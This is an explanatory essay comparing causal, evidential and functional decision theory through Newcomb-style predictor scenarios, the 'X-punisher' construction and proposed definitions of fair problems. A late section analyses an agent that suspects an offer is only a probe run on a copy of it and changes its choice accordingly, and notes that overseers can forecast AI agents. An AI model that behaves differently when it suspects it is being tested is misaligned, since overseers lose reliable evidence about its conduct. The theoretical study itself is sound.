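# Predictor scenarios as evidence for comparing AI decision theories

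## What are causal, evidential and functional decision theory, and what is a predictor?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it isn't sure what its choices will lead to. Several rival theories agree about nearly every ordinary decision, so philosophers compare them using thought experiments in which the theories disagree. Many of these involve a predictor, which is anything that forms an accurate expectation about an agent and acts on it before the agent chooses.

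Suppose a predictor of this kind works out what an agent will do and sets the payoffs accordingly before the agent acts. The agent then follows its decision theory and gets $1,000, when a follower of some other theory would have got $1,000,000. Poor results are usually a fair reason to suspect a method. But the predictor might have decided in advance to pay nothing to anyone who follows that theory, whatever they choose, and then the loss seems to be better evidence about the predictor than about the theory. Whether the loss counts against the theory therefore depends largely on what the theories recommend and on exactly what the predictor is reacting to.

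Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) are long-standing rivals. Functional decision theory (FDT) is newer. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* as an improvement on the other two. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with advanced AI.

### Expected utility

Under all three theories, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. An act is something the agent does, such as taking a box. The utility of an outcome is a number for how much the agent values it. In the examples below, one dollar counts as one unit of utility, so a second million is worth as much as the first. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable that outcome is *if* the agent performs the act. The theories differ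 in how they interpret the "if" in this definition.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives an example of why the "if" matters. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. He has forgotten that studying makes him more likely to pass. Suppose passing is worth 100, studying reduces utility by 10, and his chance of passing is 90% if he studies and 50% if he doesn't. Studying then has an expected utility of 80, and not studying has an expected utility of 50.

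In the student's case, studying is both a sign that he will pass and a cause of his passing, so it makes no difference how one reads the "if". But something can be evidence for an outcome without causing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will also land heads, even though the first toss has no effect on the second. On EDT, an agent should weigh outcomes by what its act is evidence for, while on CDT it should weigh them by what its act causes.

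A decision procedure is the method an agent uses to reach a choice. Two agents can make the same choice by very different reasoning. A disposition, also called a policy, is what an agent would do in each situation it might face, including situations that never come up. For example, someone who would repay any loan has that disposition even if nobody ever lends them money.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case for distinguishing the theories, and Nozick (1969) first discussed it in print in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent is offered two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Beforehand, a predictor studied the agent and forecast its choice. If it predicted one-boxing, it put $1,000,000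 in box B; otherwise it left the box empty. The contents are already fixed when the agent chooses.

| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick asked readers to imagine having "enormous confidence" in a being's predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares assume the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the calculations below use that figure.

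**Evidential decision theory.** An EDT agent chooses the act that has the highest expected utility given that it performs that act. In symbols, it picks the act *a* that maximizes

E(U | Act = a),

which is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability conditional on *a*. The conditional probability is the ordinary one: how confident the agent would be of the outcome on learning that it had done *a*. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) sums the rule up as choosing "the most auspicious action". In Newcomb's problem it gives

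- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

so the EDT agent takes one box, with a great deal to spare. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 as the EDT agent's figure for one-boxing. That can't be right on their own probabilities, which give the box a 99% chance of being full, and for the FDT agent they print $990,000 with the same chance and the same prize. Nothing in their argument hangs on the slip.)

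The predictor can be much less accurate than this and EDT will still recommend one-boxing. If the predictor is right with probability R, the expected value of one-boxing is R × $1,000,000 and that of two-boxing is $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that one-boxing is worth more when R exceeds 0.5005. At 60% accuracy, the EDT agent compares $600,000 for one-boxing with $401,000 for two-boxing. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at 60%. Neal, who favours two-boxing in any realistic version of the problem, suspects that many people would still take one.

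These calculations assume that the agent knows nothing about itself that gives the forecast away. Neal borrows a story in which a predictor called Cassandra is right 99% of the time. A contestant knows that Cassandra asked her only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy, and she answered yes. She also knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out before deciding that the opaque box is empty. An EDT agent would then take both boxes, because one-boxing would no longer be evidence that the box holds the million. A predictor that is right about 99% of the public is therefore not necessarily 99% reliable for a particular agent, given what that agent knows about itself. Neal counts a case as a genuine Newcomb problem only if the two rates match.

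**Causal decision theory.** A CDT agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. It maximizes

E(U | do(Act = a)).

The do() comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and stands for an intervention. The agent starts with a map of what causes what. It sets its act to *a* by hand, recomputes everything that lies causally downstream of the act, and leaves everything else as it was. Box B's contents are not downstream of the choice, since the predictor filled or didn't fill the box some time ago. So whatever probability *p* the agent gives to the box being full, it must use the same *p* for both options:

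- one-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is $1,000 better for every value of *p*, so the CDT agent takes both boxes without needing to know *p*.

A CDT agent that knows itself will realize that the predictor expected it to two-box, and will put *p* at about 0.01. It then expects $11,000 from two-boxing, and *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives the same figure for a CDT agent's prospects. The EDT agent also values two-boxing at $11,000, but the two agents disagree about what one-boxing would have brought. The CDT agent puts it at $10,000 and the EDT agent at $990,000.

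Causal decision theorists have formulated their theory in several ways. Robert Stalnaker suggested one in a 1972 letter, using the probability that a state *would* obtain if the agent were to perform a given act, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms instead built the causal facts into their descriptions of the possible states of the world. All these versions yield two-boxing in the standard Newcomb problem.

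CDT's recommendation can depend on how the agent believes the predictor works. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, and that an agent facing the boxes could then not tell whether it was the original or the simulation. If it might be the simulation, its choice might *cause* the predictor to fill the box. Suppose the agent assigns probability q to being the simulation and cares about how much money the original gets. One-boxing then gains $1,000,000 with probability q and costs $1,000 with probability 1 − q, so a CDT agent one-boxes once q is above roughly one in a thousand. The agent is still following CDT, but it has different beliefs about what its choice might cause.

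**Functional decision theory.** An FDT agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results wherever that output matters, including inside predictions of it. Write F for the output of the procedure that the agent is running, on the information it has. The agent picks the *a* that maximizes

E(U | do(F = a)).

The only visible change from CDT is that the agent intervenes on F instead of on its physical act. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the effect with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7336, you can be confident that the other will too. It would be odd to imagine one correctly giving a different answer while the other's answer stayed the same. They say that two systems computing the same function "subjunctively depend" on it, and they count an accurate model of an agent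 as close enough to a second calculator.

When an FDT agent facing the boxes imagines its procedure returning "two boxes", it must also imagine the predictor's model returning "two boxes", in which case box B is probably empty. When it imagines "one box", box B is probably full. No signal travels back in time, and the agent doesn't believe that one does. It takes one box because the expected payoff is $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both.

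The same reasoning applies without a predictor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version in which the players are psychological twins and the payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem. Each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects because its act has no effect on its twin. An FDT agent cooperates because it regards the twin's choice as a second output of the procedure it is running. An EDT agent also cooperates, because its own cooperation is good evidence that its twin will cooperate.

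An obvious objection is that an FDT agent knows it is a one-boxer, so it is already 99% sure that box B is full and should take the extra $1,000 as well. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that to evaluate taking the money, the agent must imagine its decision procedure giving the other output, and in that imagined world the box is probably empty. A causal decision theorist will object that the box in front of the agent is already full or empty, so a world in which the predictor did something else is irrelevant to the choice. The two sides disagree about what an agent should hold fixed when it asks what would happen if it chose differently, and I don't think either is making an arithmetical mistake.

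CDT can draw on Pearl's account of how to discover causal structure from observation and experiment, but when Yudkowsky and Soares wrote, nobody had given FDT a similar account for subjunctive dependence. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Levinstein and Soares (2020) defend FDT against both rivals in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, but they admit that a full statement of it still needs two things: an account of what would follow if a given procedure returned an output that it logically can't return, and a measure of how similar two algorithms are. An FDT agent can get by without these when it faces a perfect copy of itself or a 99% accurate predictor, but when the predictor has only a rough idea of how the agent thinks, it's less clear how much of the prediction the agent should imagine changing along with its choice.

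### The smoking lesion

EDT and FDT have recommended the same acts so far, and the smoking lesion is the usual example of a case where they differ. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer only 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent that takes smoking as a sure sign of the lesion refrains, because it gets the same figures as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking. A CDT agent smokes, because refraining removes no lesions. An FDT agent also smokes, because the lesion contains no model of the agent's reasoning, so nothing about the cancer depends on what its decision procedure returns. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*,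 points out that statisticians call this pattern confounding, and he uses the case as his running example because he finds it relatively uncontroversial. But it is weaker evidence against EDT than that suggests. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an agent who feels the craving learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking, so a careful EDT agent may smoke after all, though Yudkowsky and Soares note that the same defence would lead it to take two boxes in Newcomb's problem. They also concede that in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so the correlation wouldn't exist, and they advise philosophers to drop the example.

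### What a predictor may respond to

A predictor can be as ordinary as a lender who forecasts defaults well and turns down an applicant because she expects him to default. AI makes the question practical because people can copy a program exactly, inspect its workings and test it repeatedly. An overseer (whoever tests, monitors or decides the use of an AI agent) may therefore be able to forecast its behaviour well. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) already compares AI agents by how often they give the same answers to Newcomb-like questions. One of these questions concerns exact copies of an agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other.

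A predictor's payment rule is separate from its method of forecasting. Cassandra looks only at a contestant's field of study, but she fills the box according to the choice she expects. Another predictor might read all of an agent's source code and still pay only according to the choice it expects. For judging a decision theory by its winnings, the payment rule is what matters, and it may depend on any of four things.

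A predictor may respond to the agent's choice in the problem at hand. Newcomb's predictor, for example, gives the million to anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reason. We can call this a choice-based scenario. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an "alphabetical decision theory" whose followers always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet. In English, "one box" comes before "two boxes", so the alphabetical agent gets the million in Newcomb's problem, as do followers of EDT and FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this kind of problem fair, though some causal decision theorists reply that it merely rewards irrationality.

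A predictor may respond to the decision procedure itself. For example, it could give the million only to agents that use the alphabetical rule. Box B would then be empty for an FDT agent whatever its procedure output, so an FDT agent that knew the rule would take both boxes and get $1,000. If it took only one box, as the alphabetical agent does, it would get nothing. This report calls a case a procedure-punishing scenario when the predictor responds to how the agent decides, regardless of what the agent chooses. Nozick's original problem has a small element of this, since the predictor leaves box B empty for anyone who chooses at random, for instance by tossing a coin. Neal objects that one might as well withhold the million from people whose deliberations involve logarithms.

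A predictor may respond to the choice an agent would make in a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to exactly those agents she expects would two-box in Newcomb's problem. The agent isn't offered any boxes and may have nothing to decide. The mind reader is rewarding the disposition to two-box, so CDT agents get the money and EDT and FDT agents do not.

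Finally, a predictor may respond to a fixed copy of some agent. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who makes the same choice as the copy. Most players can avoid punishment by choosing differently. The original FDT agent can't, because the copy runs the same procedure on the same problem, so it is punished whichever option it takes. If the copy is of a CDT agent instead, the original CDT agent can't avoid punishment.

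## What follows if a predictor can punish any decision procedure?

A predictor who pays only followers of the alphabetical rule could just as easily pay everyone except followers of CDT, or everyone except followers of FDT. No decision procedure is immune to this. It's tempting to conclude that predictor scenarios can never favour one theory over another, because a critic can always invent a scenario in which the favourite does badly. That doesn't follow, and the temptation comes largely from running together two claims:

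- For every decision procedure, there is some predictor that punishes it.
- There is a single predictor that punishes every decision procedure.

The claim that every decision procedure is punished by some predictor differs from the claim that a single predictor punishes every procedure. If each procedure has its own punisher, no theory wins everywhere, but one theory might still beat its rivals in ninety-nine scenarios out of a hundred. A predictor that punishes every procedure is like one that leaves the box empty for everyone. Followers of every theory get nothing, so the scenario can't be used to rank the theories.

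*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) contains a mathematical version of the same contrast. It concerns AIXI, an idealized agent that starts with a prior, which gives some probability to every computable environment, and picks the policy with the highest expected reward. For an AIXI with a finite lifetime, the paper constructs a prior under which all policies are equally good. Under this prior, it is as if random bits scrambled the agent's actions before they took effect, so no action looks more promising than any other. The paper also proves that for each policy there is a different prior under which that policy alone is optimal, because the prior makes it very likely that any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever.

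### How to build the punisher

The recipe for punishing a given procedure is short.

1. Pick any decision procedure and call it X.
2. Give the predictor a way to tell X-users from everyone else. If the agents are programs, it can read their source code.
3. Have the predictor put $1,000,000 in a box for anyone who doesn't use X, and leave the box empty for anyone who does.
4. Let the agent open the box, and add any other choices you like.

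An agent that uses X doesn't get the million, whatever it chooses. Knowing the rule doesn't help unless the agent learns it early enough to stop using X. The recipe works for any X, including CDT, EDT, FDT and theories nobody has thought of yet.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) use the same trick in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which studies programs that read each other's source code and then play a single round of the game. They prove in one line that no program can get the best achievable result against every opponent, because for any program X one can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. With the payoffs from the twin version above, X gets at most $1,000 from this opponent, while another program that defects gets $1,001,000.

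Requiring predictors to ignore an agent's code and respond only to its behaviour would not solve the problem. Barasz and colleagues also consider a class of programs that respond only to what they can prove about how their opponents act. If two programs in this class ever behave differently, some third program in the class cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. Their example is TrollBot, which cooperates with you only if it can prove that you would cooperate with a program that always defects. Cooperating with an unconditional defector only lowers your payoff, so TrollBot rewards you for a mistake you would make in a different match.

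A predictor can punish a decision theory in the same indirect way. The mind reader who rewards would-be two-boxers only needs to know what an agent would do with Newcomb's boxes, not what CDT is. Schwarz makes this a full decision problem, Newcomb's Revenge, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. The boxes and options are the same as before, but a demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she thinks the agent would take both boxes in the *original* Newcomb problem, and nothing if she thinks it would take one. Everyone should take both boxes here, as Schwarz says in the comments. A CDT agent does so and leaves with $1,001,000. An FDT agent also does so but leaves with $1,000, because it would have taken one box in the original problem. An EDT agent fares no better than the FDT agent, since it would also have taken one box there.

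Even without a predictor, no policy wins in every environment. Take two policies that at some point act differently. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* describes a "buddy environment" that leads both of them to that point, then gives the maximum reward forever to any agent that acts as the first policy does and nothing to any other agent. Since a buddy environment can be built for either policy, neither can do at least as well as the other in every environment and better in at least one. A policy that loses in a buddy environment does so out of ignorance, since an agent that knew how the environment worked could take the rewarded action. In the recipe above, by contrast, an X-user loses to the X-punisher even when it knows everything.

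### What the loss is evidence of

Yudkowsky and Soares concede most of this. They grant that one can punish agents for using a particular procedure, or for behaving rationally in a different problem. They write that no theory outperforms all others in every setting, and that "dominance of that form is impossible". But they deny that such a loss tells us which theory is better for making decisions, and they apply this to rival theories as well as their own. In their cosmic ray problem, a CDT agent takes $100. CDT agents would do badly in a game that punishes everyone who would take that $100, but Yudkowsky and Soares say this is no evidence against CDT.

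They don't spell out why it isn't evidence, but the usual account of evidence gives a reason. An observation supports a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The strength of the support is the likelihood ratio,

P(observation | X is correct) / P(observation | X is not correct),

and one multiplies one's prior odds by this number to get one's new odds. Now let the observation be that X-users got nothing from the X-punisher while everyone else got a million. If X is the correct theory, this was bound to happen, because the predictor's rule guarantees it. If X is a terrible theory, it was also bound to happen. The ratio is 1/1, so someone who thought the odds were three to one in favour of X should still think so afterwards.

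Most failures, unlike a loss to the X-punisher, are evidence against the theory that led to them. Suppose that followers of a correct theory lose money on a certain kind of investment 20% of the time, and followers of a flawed one lose money 60% of the time. Seeing an X-user lose money then has a likelihood ratio of one third, which reduces odds of three to one in favor of X being correct to even odds. The loss is informative because flawed reasoning makes it more likely, whereas the X-punisher penalizes X-users whether or not X is correct.

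No decision theory's followers get the most in every possible scenario, because for any procedure we can describe a predictor that punishes the agents who use it. If the correct theory had to meet this standard, X's loss would refute X, but similar losses would refute every other theory too. The standard therefore can't help us choose between CDT, EDT and FDT.

It's more reasonable to ask which theory does best in the world the agent actually lives in. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), MacAskill says that if the world burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want his child to adopt any other theory. Schwarz makes a similar point in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018): if someone is set to punish FDT agents and to offer CDT agents great options, an engineer would be wise not to build an FDT agent. Both points seem right, but the engineer has reason to avoid FDT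 because she knows this punisher exists. The mere possibility of one gives her no guidance, because punishers of CDT agents are possible too. She needs to know how likely the various punishers are.

The likelihood argument is awkward for one-boxers in one respect, because the rules of Newcomb's problem also guarantee that they will usually get the million, whether or not one-boxing is rational. Their winnings count as evidence for one-boxing only with an extra premise, such as that a rational agent gets the best result its choices make available. Defenders of FDT and causal decision theorists disagree about whether one-boxing makes the million available. But nobody thinks that an X-user facing the X-punisher could have got the money by choosing differently, so this premise doesn't turn the loss into evidence against X.

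### Newcomb's Revenge and Newcomb's Apology

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses how much each scenario should count. It defends FDT against a critic who raised Newcomb's Revenge. The post responds with a mirror image, Newcomb's Apology, in which the predictor fills the opaque box if the agent would take *one* box in the original problem. It adds two predictors who respond directly to the agent's theory, one rewarding CDT agents and the other FDT agents. If the predictions are perfect, the payoffs are as follows.

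| Scenario | FDT agent | CDT agent | FDT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Predictor rewards CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Predictor rewards FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

The post scores each theory by its weighted average payoff across the scenarios, with weights that add up to 1. It then argues that Revenge and Apology are in some sense symmetrical, as are the two predictors who look at the agent's theory. If the two scenarios in each pair get equal weights, their entries in the last column cancel, and only Newcomb's problem is left. With a weight of 20% on each of the five scenarios, the FDT agent averages $600,400 and the CDT agent $400,600. FDT's lead of $199,800 is exactly 20% of its lead in Newcomb's problem.

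The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the weights being equal. If Newcomb's problem stays at 20%, Revenge rises to 50% and the other three scenarios get 10% each, the FDT agent averages $400,600 and the CDT agent $600,800. A smaller imbalance can also put CDT ahead. If Newcomb's problem has a weight of 1%, Revenge 2% and Apology 1%, and the theories do equally well in all other situations, FDT gains $9,990 from Newcomb's problem but loses a net $10,000 on Revenge and Apology, which leaves CDT ahead by $10. In general, if the two theory-readers cancel, CDT comes out ahead whenever the weight of Revenge exceeds that of Apology by more than 99.9% of the weight of Newcomb's problem.

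*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that a policy can be singled out for punishment even when a comparison includes every computable environment. A well-known proposal measures a policy's intelligence by adding up its rewards over all these environments, each with some positive weight, on a scale where the total lies between 0 and 1. If a policy is optimal for one set of weights, there is another set under which it scores at most 0.01 (or any smaller positive number) while others score at least 0.99. This second set puts nearly all the weight on an environment where the policy's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum. Conversely, some set of weights brings "do nothing" as close as you like to the top score. Including every scenario therefore doesn't make a comparison neutral, because somebody still has to choose the weights.

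### No free lunch

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* compares this problem to the no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning. Roughly, these theorems state that if every possible world counts equally, no method of learning from examples beats any other on average in cases it hasn't seen. Suppose it has been sunny for two days, and one method predicts that tomorrow will be the same while another predicts the opposite. If both outcomes count equally, each method is right half the time. But if we have reason to give the sunny outcome a weight of 90%, the first method is right 90% of the time and the second 10%. The theorem is still true but doesn't apply here, because the weights aren't uniform. People go on using machine learning for this reason, and the post recommends looking for a prior whenever one runs into a no-free-lunch theorem.

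That's good advice, but following it consistently weakens the post's own argument. If we gave equal weight to every way of attaching payoffs to dispositions, Newcomb's problem would need a mirror image too, and FDT's lead would disappear. The post doesn't include one, but Schwarz in effect does, because he regards Revenge as the counterpart of Newcomb's problem and no more or less far-fetched. If those two scenarios each get a weight of one half, the FDT agent averages $500,500 and the CDT agent $501,000. If we add Apology and weight all three equally, FDT leads by $333,000 on average. So we can't use symmetry to compare the theories until we've decided which scenarios to include and which of them mirror each other.

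One could justify treating Newcomb's problem differently by arguing that situations like it are common and situations like Revenge are rare. A commenter on Schwarz's post argues that people constantly decide whether to trust each other based on character, which resembles Newcomb's problem, while demons who punish the trustworthy are rare. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anything like TrollBot would arise naturally, though they don't know how to formalize this reasoning. Schwarz, however, thinks that Newcomb's problem itself practically never comes up in a world like ours, and that an engineer who wants agents to cooperate could build CDT agents that care about others. None of them gives figures for how often such situations occur. Whether the people and programs that oversee AI agents ever punish decision procedures is also a factual question that thought experiments can't settle.

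If the rarity claim is true, it supports FDT more strongly than symmetry can, because hostile scenarios that are rare enough don't have to be cancelled by favorable ones. Suppose situations like Newcomb's problem have a weight of 1%, which gives FDT a lead of $9,990. If Revenge and the predictor who rewards CDT each have a weight of at most 0.1%, together they reduce that lead by at most $2,000, even if Apology and the predictor who rewards FDT have zero weight.

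The post relies mainly on a different justification. It restricts the comparison to problems in which the agent knows its situation, including what simulations of it there may be, and the predictor can simulate the agent's actions but has no access to its decision theory. Apart from one dispute about what the simulated agent knows, this resembles how Yudkowsky and Soares confine their claim for FDT to "fair" problems, and the restriction needs a defence. MacAskill objects that claiming victory in a class of problems without defining the class or explaining why it's interesting is a pretty weak argument.

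### When one problem may be a probe for another

The dispute about the simulated agent casts doubt on the table above. In Newcomb's Revenge, the demon has to find out what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem. She might do this by running a copy of the agent and offering it Newcomb's boxes. If the copy believes the offer is genuine, an FDT agent's copy takes one box, and the real agent gets $1,000. But if the agent knows that such offers are only probes for Newcomb's Revenge, its copy takes both boxes. The real agent then also takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, just like a CDT agent. As *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* points out, FDT loses in Revenge only if the demon fools the copy.

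A reader objected in the comments that a copy which knows it's only a probe would be no use for predicting what the agent does in a real Newcomb problem. The reply was that the copy doesn't need to know this, because taking seriously that it *might* be a probe is enough to change its answer. The reply's example uses two problems. In Mini Newcomb, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque one may hold $1,000. In Bloody Revenge, the sums are $1 million and $1 billion, and the billion goes to agents that would take both boxes in Mini Newcomb. An FDT agent that considers only Mini Newcomb takes one box. If it thinks the offer may be a probe for Bloody Revenge, it weighs the $999 it gains by one-boxing if the offer is genuine against the $1 billion it gains by two-boxing if the offer is a probe. It should then take both boxes if the probability of a probe is above about one in a million.

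So an FDT agent has no fixed answer to Mini Newcomb or to the original problem. The first row of the table lists $1,000,000 on the assumption that the agent ignores the other rows. Schwarz had already asked in 2018 whether an FDT agent that imagines its theory giving a different answer in one problem can hold fixed the theory's answers in other problems. If it can't, he observed, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

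This damages the post's scoring method, but an FDT agent can avoid some of the losses. Suppose it knows the weights but can't tell a genuine Newcomb problem from a probe for Revenge or Apology. It decides whether to one-box by adding up what one-boxing would gain or lose it across the three scenarios, the same sum that gave FDT's lead over CDT. If the total is positive, it takes one box. Otherwise it takes both and does as well as a CDT agent. With the weights of 20%, 50% and 10% that put FDT $200,200 behind, the agent would two-box in Newcomb's problem and match CDT at $600,800. Only a predictor that checks its decision theory directly could still make it do worse than a CDT agent.

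The agent does need to weight the scenarios roughly correctly, and the reader who raised the objection doubted that an AI could safely assume it had. How much this matters depends on the stakes. With the original sums, and leaving Apology aside, the agent only has to judge whether a genuine Newcomb problem is more likely than a probe for Revenge. In Mini Newcomb it has to judge whether the chance of a billion-dollar probe is above or below one in a million, and it's hard to see what evidence would let anyone judge that reliably.

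## What makes a predictor scenario a fair test?

Nobody knows how common the various predictors are, so defenders of FDT usually set some scenarios aside as unfair and compare the theories on the rest. This helps only if they can identify the unfair scenarios without first checking which theory wins them. Their definitions of fairness all limit which facts about an agent may affect its payoff. The strictest allows only what the agent has already done, while the loosest allows anything it would do in any situation.

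### What may affect the payoff

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, which sets out a forerunner of FDT, Yudkowsky (2010) calls a problem "action-determined" if nothing about the agent affects its payoff except acts it has already performed. Most everyday choices are roughly like this. A shopper who pays for bread gets bread, whatever the baker expected her to buy. Newcomb's problem isn't action-determined, because the predictor fills box B or leaves it empty before the agent acts.

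Yudkowsky prefers a wider class, which he calls "decision-determined". In this class, the payoff may also depend on what the agent is going to choose, as long as the agent actually faces that decision at some point in the problem. To check whether a problem qualifies, he writes out the steps that produce the payoff. In Newcomb's problem, two steps involve the agent. At 7 a.m. the predictor fills box B if the agent will take one box, and at 8 a.m. the agent takes one box or two. Both steps depend only on which boxes the agent chooses, not on other facts about it such as its age, source code or reasons. The steps may also involve chance. If the predictor fills the box for one-boxers with a probability of 90%, two one-boxers may receive different sums, but both had the same chance of finding the box full.

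He looks at the steps because a record of past results can mislead. Suppose everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week. Vaccine B makes people with a certain gene ill for a month and everyone else ill for a day, but so far only people with the gene have taken it. Judging by the record, the length of illness would seem to depend only on the vaccine. Someone who knew all this and lacked the gene would be foolish to take A.

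A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit is hard to fit to Yudkowsky's wording. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert. Taking him to town would cost her $20, and she will do it only if she expects him to pay her $100 when they arrive. If he would refuse to pay, she leaves him there, and he never faces the decision she was predicting. Yudkowsky and Soares's later phrase, the agent's behaviour "in the dilemma at hand", can include what the agent would have done at a point it never reached. They add in a footnote that they would really like FDT to choose a policy instead of a single act.

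The payoff could even depend on the agent's whole disposition, including its choices in other problems. The classes would then be nested. The X-punisher stands for any predictor that reads an agent's decision procedure.

| Problem | Only acts already performed may count | Choices in this problem may count | The whole disposition may count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying bread | fair | fair | fair |
| Newcomb's problem | unfair | fair | fair |
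| Newcomb's Revenge | unfair | unfair | fair |
| The X-punisher | unfair | unfair | unfair |

### Same choices, same payoffs

All three proposals imply that agents who choose alike should fare alike, however they reason. Let c(X) be the choices that an agent using procedure X makes in a given problem, including what it would do at points it doesn't reach, and let V(X) be its expected payoff there. The problem meets the condition if, for any two procedures X and Y,

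if c(X) = c(Y), then V(X) = V(Y).

Equivalently, a single function *f* maps every agent's choice to an expected payoff, so that V(X) = f(c(X)). In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, f(one box) is $990,000 and f(two boxes) is $11,000. No such function exists for the X-punisher, because two agents can open the same box and only one of them finds a million dollars in it.

The loosest proposal replaces c(X) with the agent's choices in every problem. The strictest keeps c(X) but lets a choice affect the payoff only after the agent has acted on it.

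Yudkowsky then describes an agent called Gloria, who knows *f* and picks whatever choice has the highest value. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, she compares an expected $900,000 for one box with $101,000 for two and takes one box. No agent can do better on average in any problem of this kind. Yudkowsky adds that this doesn't yet make her rational.

Gloria has to know *f*, and Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar requirement. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. An example in Yudkowsky's earlier paper shows why the beliefs need to be accurate. An agent can press a brown button for $1,000 or an orange one for $10,000, but the orange button also cancels a $1,000,000 deposit due to reach the agent's account on Wednesday. A CDT agent that hasn't heard about the deposit presses orange and ends up $991,000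 worse off than if it had pressed brown. An EDT or FDT agent with the same information would make the same mistake, so it would be odd to blame any of the theories.

### Acting differently from a copy

The game in which someone punishes anyone who acts like a stored copy of an FDT agent causes trouble for this definition. Yudkowsky and Soares call their FDT agent Fiona and their CDT agent Carl. Suppose the copy of Fiona has already pressed one of two buttons. A player gets $1,000,000 for pressing the other button and nothing for pressing the same one.

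If the copy pressed left, f(left) is $0 and f(right) is $1,000,000 for every player. Nobody predicts the player, so if we treat the copy as part of the environment, the game passes the strictest test, just as buying bread does. Fiona still can't win, because she always presses the same button as her copy. Carl wins if he can work out what the copy did.

The same construction works against any procedure that doesn't randomize. For any such procedure X, there is a game that rewards acting differently from X, so agents who use X lose. No such procedure can therefore get the best result on every problem, even among problems where agents who make the same choice get the same result. That condition was supposed to exclude predictors that punish a particular procedure, but it allows one for every procedure that doesn't randomize.

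The requirement of accurate beliefs might help, depending on how we read it. If it only rules out false beliefs, Fiona meets it, since she can know that the copy will do whatever she does. If it means that the agent must know which button pays, as Gloria does, Fiona can't meet it. If she knew that right paid, she would press right, but the copy would have known the same thing and pressed right too, so left would pay. On this reading, the game isn't a fair test of Fiona, though it can still be a fair test of Carl. Fairness would then depend on who is playing, and we would have to check that a problem was fair to both theories before using it to compare them.

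This game seems intuitively unfair to Fiona, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing her result with Carl's in the corresponding game of acting differently from Carl. Carl loses that game, so the comparison favors neither of them. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a principled and general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another. One could let problems mention only "a copy of whoever is playing" and no particular program, but that would also exclude a Prisoner's Dilemma against a specific known opponent, which is an ordinary situation.

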